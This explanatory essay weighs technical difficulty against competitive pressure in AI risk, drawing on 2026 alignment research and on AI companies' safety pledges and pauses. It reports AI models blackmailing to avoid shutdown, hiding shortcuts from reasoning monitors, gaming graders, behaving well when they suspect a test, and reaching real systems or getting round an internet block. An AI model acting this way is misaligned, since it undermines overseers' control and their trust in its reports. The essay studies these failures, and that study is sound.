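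The models in which rivals choose only once also leave out punishment. If rivals meet repeatedly, each can slow down on the condition that the other does too, and speed up again if the other does. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied two companies that respond to each other's progress in this way. They found that the companies can keep racing indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

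In such models, secrecy about current work can undermine an agreement to go slowly, because it gives a company time to cheat before its rivals respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that companies see each other's new capabilities only after a delay, as they do when a laboratory uses a model internally before releasing it. The longer the delay, the further ahead a company can get by cheating, and the more it gains. Where there is no agreement, though, companies may race less intensely if they don't know how strong their rivals are.

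### Believed and actual danger

A developer's decision to build a system depends on how dangerous it thinks the system is, but the outcome depends on how dangerous the system actually is. The puzzle at the start treats perceived and actual danger as the same thing, and the argument that self-interest stops a fatal race works only to the extent that they match.

Suppose two developers face Grace's payoffs, and one thinks the chance of destruction is 20% while the other thinks it is 60%. The optimist expects to gain by building, whatever the other does. The pessimist would prefer that nobody built, but if the optimist will build anyway, the pessimist expects to lose 10 by refraining and only 7 by joining in. So both build, even though the pessimist thinks the technology will probably be fatal. A pessimist would stay out only if they put the danger above 90%, and the optimist would still build.

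If the true risk is 80%, the optimist's error has exposed everyone to it. If it is 5%, the pessimist was wrong to want to stop, and a pause would have denied people the benefits of AI while adding little safety.

Partial technical progress can increase the risk. Suppose that both developers correctly put the danger at 50% and trust each other enough to hold back, so the actual risk is zero. Researchers then reduce the danger to 40%. Each developer would now do better by building even if the other held back, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and both build a system with a 40% chance of destroying everyone. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*, and found that safety research can raise the total risk until the technology is fairly safe, after which every further improvement lowers it. In Grace's game, if the danger falls from 40% to 5%, both developers still build,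 but disaster is one-eighth as likely.

Racing also makes a safe system harder to build. *Against racing to AGI* argues that faster development gives safety researchers less time to study systems at each level of ability, so they have learned less by the time the next level arrives. A developer who assumes an unhurried project when estimating the danger will therefore underestimate it if there is a race. In the earlier formula for risk, the probability that nobody finds a safe method in time (*H*) and the probability that someone builds anyway (*A*) can affect each other. Some developers may stop if they can see that *H* is high, which lowers *A*, but *H* rises if they speed up out of fear of one another.

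Rivals are therefore least likely to hold back because of a technical problem they can't see. Even a selfish company has a reason to wait if its system misbehaves in every test, but not if the system is deceptive and behaves perfectly until its release. The company's rivals, meanwhile, see only that it is about to win.

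## How hard is it proving to make AI systems safe?

By the end of 2026, AI developers could often reduce a particular kind of misbehaviour once they could observe and measure it. They were much less able to tell whether the improvement would hold in untested situations, and some of their ways of checking were getting worse. A failure is strong evidence that making AI safe is technically difficult only if more care and time would not have prevented it, because a patient developer with no competitors would have plenty of both.

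### A fault that Anthropic found and reduced

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models faced fictional workplace dilemmas. In one, a model reads company emails and learns that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 family, sometimes tried to blackmail the employee.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the main cause of such behaviour was a gap in the safety training, rather than training that had rewarded it by mistake. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but the test let the model act by using software tools. With little training for that situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. It behaved worse when the scenario gave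 the AI a name other than Claude.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on dilemmas like those in the test. The researchers tried this and several alternatives on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often each version chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, averaged over three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Bad choices |
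|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these explained examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a *user* has a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

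Examples of good behaviour helped little unless they included good reasons. The advice conversations looked least like the test, yet they worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples and used only about 1/28 as much text. Their quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and the rate of bad choices was 19% when the researchers skipped that step.

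Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test scores, but separate automated audits, which looked for a wider range of misbehaviour, did not find less of it. The version trained on advice did better in the audits too. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had already used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

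Another remedy was to train models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later training. Tice and colleagues had found a similar effect with invented documents, which makes it more likely that models learn bad behaviour from the text they are trained on.

With more care, Anthropic could have included tools in its safety training from the start, which would probably have prevented the original fault. More time helped the company find the gap and largely close it, as a patient developer probably would have. A developer in a hurry might have trained the model on cases resembling the test and moved on once it saw the blackmail stop.

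The researchers say they do not fully understand why the methods work and that they tested them mostly on small and medium-sized models. They also do not expect the methods to stop *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

### AI systems that do the repairs

If AI can do alignment research, a developer may need much less time to make a system safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then tried to improve on the resulting scores.

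The best methods substantially reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test the agents had not been optimising for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, did less well. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve the results.

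This is some of the best evidence against the technical-difficulty claim, because the improvements took few resources and carried over to new tests. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests can already measure. They contrast these with problems such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, where people have to judge the answer and may be wrong. An automated researcher could make mistakes on those problems that nobody notices. The experiment suggests that developers can repair known faults quickly, but it does not show how they would find the others.

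### A penalty that hid the cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. A model may write, for example, that it will make a program pass its tests without fixing the underlying bug. An accident at Google shows why punishing the model for writing such things can backfire.

In one training run, Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the company's full safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

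Someone reading only the reasoning could therefore have caught about 89% of the shortcuts at the start, but only about 64% at the end. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. In a similar run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The experiment was small and wasn't part of any product.

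More care would have prevented this accident. Google gives the run as an example of why its policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But the policy only keeps the cheating visible. To stop it, developers have to reward the right solutions, which is hard when their checks cannot tell clever solutions from clever cheating. Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

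Written reasoning may also become less informative without any accident, because a more capable model may need to write less down. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models has changed its plans, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

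More time could help here if researchers used it to develop other ways of observing a model. Lindsey's team once aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. It now focuses more on tools that can improve safety within 18 months, including ones that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

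Developers can also miss a problem because nobody has thought to measure it. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. No one knew this when the model came out because the test for it did not yet exist, so even a careful developer who ran every available test would have missed it.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with the success other Anthropic researchers reported in May, but they too found that the most obvious kind of training failed to carry over, and they tested their better methods only on older models, with a limited set of tests. In both accounts, some training generalizes well, but developers cannot yet reliably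 predict which training will.

Yudkowsky put this problem at the centre of *AGI Ruin*, and the 2026 evidence supports him on how often good behaviour fails to carry over in current models. But changing the training data made a large difference, which counts against the stronger view that nothing can be done about the problem.

Some failures that look like bad generalization have simpler causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

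The four incidents are better evidence of carelessness than of technical difficulty, because correct settings would have prevented them all. The company's first search for such incidents, covering about 141,000 transcripts, found three but missed some relevant records. The company found the fourth only while collecting material for outside evaluators. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

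It is less clear how much the incidents reveal about the models' goals. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may think it is only doing the exercise. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this among other criticisms of the company. Although the misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, it leaves open what they would have done if they had been certain the systems were real.

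### Low risk today, and the reasons for it

In August 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

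Low risk in 2026 is little evidence that alignment is easy, because the risk is low as a result of the models' limited abilities, and every improvement in those abilities removes some of the protection. A model that is safe because it is well aligned may remain safe as it becomes more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

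One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". The report gives four arguments for this claim, but each alone supports at most "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence only if they do not share a weakness.

A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a weakness, and Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise them more often than it believes.

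Passing a test is evidence that a model is safe only if an unsafe model would probably fail it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals. A model without such goals always passes their test, and a model with them passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has dangerous goals falls from 20% to about 2%.

Now suppose a model with dangerous goals suspects a test in 95% of cases and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass slightly more than 95% of the time. A pass would look just as good as before, but it would lower the evaluators' estimated probability that the model has dangerous goals only from 20% to about 19%.

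A model can also suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Evaluators can't tell from good behaviour alone whether the suspicion made a difference. They could count only the trials in which the model showed no suspicion, but there may be few of these. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent trials, evaluators can be 95% confident that it would misbehave less than about 0.3% of the time. If only 50 of those trials are free of visible suspicion, they can rule out only rates above about 6%. If the model does more of its thinking without writing it down, it may have suspected a test even in some of those 50.

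Careful evaluators can make their tests more realistic, and with more time they may learn to detect signs inside a model that it suspects a test. But they are trying to fool systems that are becoming more capable, so this problem is better evidence of technical difficulty than the accidents are. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

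### From trivial to impossible

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely used graph of how hard AI safety might be. Its scale runs from *trivial* through *the steam engine*, *the Apollo program* and *P versus NP* to *impossible*. Engineers developed the steam engine by trial and error. The Apollo program took an enormous organised effort to put people on the Moon, but the basic science was known. P versus NP is a problem in theoretical computer science that has been unsolved for more than half a century. People can spread their estimates across the scale instead of choosing one point, and Olah used the graph to argue for taking the whole range seriously.

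In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the graph to explain why he was worried even though he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned". He argued that developers had not yet met the hardest parts of the problem. If they only had to train away misbehaviour that was easy to detect, he thought alignment would be trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine, and he expected them to succeed. He was more concerned about supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, and that training on long tasks might favour systems that seek power.

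The results of 2026 fit this view well. Developers reduced blackmail and many other faults they could measure, but had more trouble judging models that may recognise tests or that reveal less of their reasoning. This does not prove that a much harder problem lies ahead, because ordinary engineering might also solve each new difficulty given enough time.

Barak, the computer scientist who disagreed with Gwern about agents, expects roughly this. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), he argues that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so developers can test safety methods now and carry over what they learn. He thinks safety, like computer security, needs several imperfect layers of protection rather than one brilliant discovery, and that developers should always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to it. He puts more trust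 in detecting misuse and misbehaviour than in preventing every instance.

Barak also thinks that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. If so, builders do not have to succeed at the first critical attempt, which removes the main reason to think that a patient builder would fail. The experiments with automated researchers strengthen his case, since such researchers make the layers of protection easier to build. However, he doubts that an AI scientist could solve the whole problem before powerful agents are in wide use.

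Barak still does not think AI will become safe without deliberate effort. Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per distance travelled took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, halving every seven and a half years. To achieve the same hundredfold improvement within a decade, AI developers would have to halve their failure rate every 18 months, while the technology changed as much as if bicycles had turned into spaceships. He also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make a model follow its rules as reliably as high-stakes uses require.

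Mowshowitz writes that if safety mainly requires good intentions and excellent operations, a company like Anthropic could correct its mistakes and succeed, but if the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim no matter which company is ahead.

### What if it is only as hard as the steam engine?

A reply to Hubinger on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, argues that even an easy problem could be fatal. In 1769 the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot completed a steam-powered vehicle after four years' work. Earlier steam engines had pumped water and never needed brakes, and Cugnot's vehicle had none. According to one story, it crashed into a wall. In the reply's thought experiment, readers must build such a vehicle in 1765 without having heard of brakes, and any serious mistake will kill them.

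Two different disasters follow from the analogy. In one, a careful developer aligns a system slightly too weak to be dangerous and then builds a superintelligence, on which the old methods fail. A little more work would fix them, but the system conceals the fault and escapes before anyone can do that work. The problem is hard because the developer gets no second attempt, even though a few more attempts would solve it. This could happen to a developer with no rivals, so by the lone-builder test the danger is technical.

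In the other, the developer knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work, either because a competitor is close behind or because its chief executive wants power. This survives the known-recipe test because the developer has the recipe and doesn't use it. It supports the competitive-pressure claim when the developer skips the work for fear of a competitor, but a chief executive who wants power could skip it even with no competitor.

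The first disaster depends on the assumption that a serious mistake kills everyone, and Barak rejects that assumption. Cugnot's vehicle hit a wall, and other engineers went on to build vehicles with brakes. The faults developers found in 2025 and 2026 were also survivable, and people learned from them. However, both sides would expect this of systems that are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

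The argument for the second disaster does not depend on how hard alignment is. The reply gives its author's rough personal estimate of a 10% chance that misaligned AI will drive humanity extinct even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. In the earlier formula for risk, this amounts to setting *H*, the chance that nobody finds a safe method in time, to zero and *B*, the chance that someone builds an unsafe system anyway, to about 0.1. Laboratory results on alignment cannot show whether that value of *B* is right, because *B* depends on what developers do when using the safe method would delay them.

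## What do AI developers do when safety and speed conflict?

In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models because of safety problems, which is evidence against the competitive-pressure claim. Evidence for it came in February of that year, when Anthropic gave up a promise to stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not make its own models safe enough. These events don't give a value for *B*, the chance that someone builds an unsafe system although a safe method exists, because nobody yet has a safe method for building superintelligence that a company could ignore. But they show how much delay and expense companies have accepted so far.

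### What the companies say they will do

Anthropic was the first company to publish a *safety framework*, a set of rules describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then need. Eleven others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. A company's plan for responding to a less careful rival is the most revealing part of its framework for the claim about competitive pressure.

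OpenAI gave its answer in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It set itself four conditions:

- It must confirm that the risks really have changed.
- It must say publicly that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
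- It must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause applies only once a rival has released something, but it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could weaken its own to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the third condition would rule this out, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" on how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

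In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will at least match their precautions. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it with no more effort or cost than the competitor, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

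Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last revised in April 2026, warns that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is a reason for common standards, but the passage does not say what Google DeepMind would do if others refused to adopt them.

| Company | If a careless rival is level or ahead | Main limit |
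|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its requirements. | The rival must already have released a high-risk system, and OpenAI must remain more protective. |
| Anthropic | It makes no promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing". | The board must approve any decision that rests largely on the danger from rivals. |
| Google DeepMind | It warns that its own safeguards may achieve little. | The warning itself neither loosens nor guarantees any safeguard. |

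None of the three promises to hold back alone in a close race with a careless rival, which is the case that matters most for the competitive-pressure claim. They might still hold back, since a company can pause without having promised to, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A revision in October 2024 made the tests more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In May 2025 the company decided that one set of security measures did not have to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It gave a technical reason, that the dangers at that level did not require such protection.

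Anthropic (2026) announced the third version on 24 February, this time citing competition as the reason. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

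Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, replies that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later back out of. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said "if needed, we will delay", and thought it would be strange to add the exception "unless other groups are not also delaying".

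Anthropic changed its promise to pause because it expected competition, before any careless rival had forced it to choose between safety and speed. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The original promise had also been easy to keep while no model was dangerous enough to trigger it. Such promises become hard to keep only as models lose their limitations, and OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that its confidence had until then come from those limitations.

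Anthropic's argument has real force, since a pause by one careful company may leave most of the danger in place. But it can mislead if every company uses it. Suppose that five companies each independently have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the total risk by only about 1.8 percentage points. If all five continue for that reason, the total stays at 9.6%. Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. It requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other developers. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparison with that danger, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

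Two later changes have opposing effects. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause even in situations its promises did not cover. In July it clarified what counts as a highly capable model, the only kind its promises to delay apply to. One way a model can qualify is if AI doubles the overall rate of progress in AI. If AI tools make research dramatically faster but other sources of progress decline enough to leave the overall rate unchanged, the model doesn't qualify on that ground. Anthropic's reason is that progress would then probably continue at its existing pace. However, a rival that was equally fast for the same reason would be just as dangerous, and so would Anthropic's own model.

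### Signs of pressure

Changes in testing are more direct evidence of pressure than changes in promises. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it also said it was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development. The company kept some human testing. That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models.

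Automated tests can be as good as human ones, and a company that can run a thousand of them overnight may learn more in a week than it once did in a month. But they are weakest on problems that nobody has yet thought to measure, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusual control over its written reasoning, and people need time to notice those problems.

Frequent releases leave less time to review each model. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That is about one model every two weeks. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of its risk reports 30 days to comment. A reviewer who needed that long for each Gemini model would still be working on one when Google released the next two.

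However, the number of releases is weak evidence of carelessness. Several models may share most of their training, so one thorough examination may cover much of what matters in all of them. During this period, Google also published a detailed account of its accidental experiment with written reasoning, which a company interested only in speed could have withheld.

Independent scorecards have given AI developers low marks for safety during years of rapid development. In its AI Safety Index for summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep human-level AI under control. These grades are more than a year old, and they do not separate the effect of competitive pressure from that of technical difficulty. A company may have a poor plan because it will not pay for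 a better one, or because nobody knows how to write one.

### Three pauses

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that AI developers sometimes put safety ahead of speed. They had different causes, and some stopped more work than others.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September to October | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | A security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and signs that a new model had dangerous hacking skills | Experimental models got round a block on internet access | No particular incident, according to Amodei |
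| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training and internal use of the most advanced models | Training of the next generation of models |
| **Length** | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the August pause. Right after the incident, OpenAI also stopped running advanced models in any research work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let each project resume only when that project was secure, giving priority to safety research. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

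OpenAI's new precautions include software that inspects a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. In 2022, Jan Leike suspected that a safety overhead of only 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. OpenAI has accepted a noticeable overhead that its customers cannot see, but this does not prove Leike wrong, because the 20% applies to only part of the company's computing.

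The same announcement contains some evidence of earlier haste. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered all training in which models used tools. That may have been a reasonable judgement that turned out wrong, or OpenAI may have skipped monitoring that a less hurried company would have done.

Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and that it was preparing to release the model with stronger safeguards. On 20 September the company stopped training again. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had exploited a flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses to reach outside services. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses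 Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that agents had probed government websites. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

The same company had to stop twice in two months, having resumed after the first pause before its precautions could contain the models. This counts against treating the first pause as proof of sufficient caution. On the other hand, the company did stop again, when it already knew the consequences of stopping.

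OpenAI is now changing its rules. In May 2026, it still described its 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and OpenAI was working on a framework to make this a rule. In its August announcement of the coming changes, OpenAI did not say what it would do if a rival was less careful.

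### Did the pauses cost anything?

OpenAI's two pauses lasted a total of 25 days. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI ability into one score, found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, stopping all progress for 25 days would have meant losing about one point, and progress did not stop completely. In November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set the record. No rival had gained a visible lasting advantage, though OpenAI might have been ahead without the pauses.

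Anthropic's delay is a harder test because no accident forced it and rivals were releasing models at the time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that delays only a release can still use the model for its own research, whereas delaying training slows that research too.

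Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to ruin the company, and some may have thought a safer product was worth more. But the rise is weak evidence that they liked the delay itself, because some may have bought shares in response to rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

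The same announcement also indicates roughly how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors did too. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. If competition explains the whole difference, it shortens Anthropic's wait by about 75% to 85%. Some of the difference may instead reflect a decision to start small with a new procedure.

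### Do the pauses refute the competitive-pressure claim?

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the fiercest competitors in the industry, and both stopped work that they could have continued. These decisions refute a strong version of the argument from competitive pressure, in which competition forces every leading developer to continue whatever the danger.

The claim defined at the beginning is only that *someone* will build or use an unsafe system, so one careful company does not disprove it. A pause would be strong evidence against the claim only if it lasted long enough for rivals to overtake the company that paused, or if rivals joined in. Neither had happened by early December 2026.

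Self-interest also explains much of what OpenAI did. A model that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and angry governments, and it may damage the developer's own systems. Any sensible company would stop to fix that. Competitive pressure is most worrying where a developer benefits from haste and other people bear most of the harm, or where the danger comes without warning.

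In terms of the earlier inequality, the pauses suggest that companies will accept a *T* (the time for safety work) of two to six weeks even when *N* (their lead) is close to zero. But they provide almost no evidence about what companies will do if the next problem takes two years to solve.

Competition can also spread precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a mechanism he calls the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from this account, but there is outside support for part of it. Eleven companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and according to GovAI these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York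 and the European Union.

Practices spread in this way when companies can adopt them without much sacrifice. Publishing a framework demands little, but even the company that introduced the promise to pause alone dropped it, and keeping that promise could have required a large sacrifice. Amodei himself accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company that stays at the front to pull others towards safety also accelerates the whole field.

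### "Someone else will build it"

This sentence is a prediction, and whether it is true depends on who "someone" is and how soon they will act. If it means that another leading American company will match a new model within months, recent experience supports it. OpenAI still had competitors during its pauses, and its model and Anthropic's were level by mid-November.

Chinese companies and developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The two groups largely overlap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index of ability. The best open-weight models trail the best public models by months. They trail the best models overall by more, because the leading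 American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

The leaders' lead of a few months is longer than any of the pauses, so they could have stopped together for six weeks without a follower overtaking them. But it is much shorter than the decades that a really hard alignment problem might need. An open-weight release also narrows everyone else's choices, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

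However, followers keep up partly by learning from the leaders' published results and sometimes by training their models on the answers of stronger ones. If the leaders stopped, followers would have less to copy and would probably slow down before they caught up. Amodei's remark that being ahead accelerates the field implies the same thing. The argument that someone else will build it is therefore least reliable when the leading developer makes it.

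Restrictions on chips could widen the gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. That month, the Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments see such restrictions. Taken at face value, the report suggests that losing the chips would halve the pace of major releases at a leading company that is trying to catch up, but would not stop them.

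Other evidence suggests that chips matter less. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in models' abilities, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power the company's models needed. Algorithms are harder to stop at a border than chips. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

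This evidence suggests that if one company holds back, someone else will probably build the system *later*, unless somebody prevents them. That is a much weaker reason for haste than the claim that someone else will build it anyway. If a rival would take another year, a company that goes ahead today removes a year in which people could have studied the danger or agreed on what to do.

### Does talk of a race create the race?

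Some critics think the prediction helps make itself true. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of a race for superintelligence between the United States and China goes beyond the evidence that China is racing. American leaders who believe in the race speed up, Chinese leaders see this and react, and each side takes the other's reaction as proof that it was racing all along.

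AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems, objected more broadly in 2025 to *technological determinism*, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. If a company's executives call a system inevitable, they make their own decision to build it sound like a fact about the world. Listeners then ask how to adapt to the system instead of whether anyone should build it.

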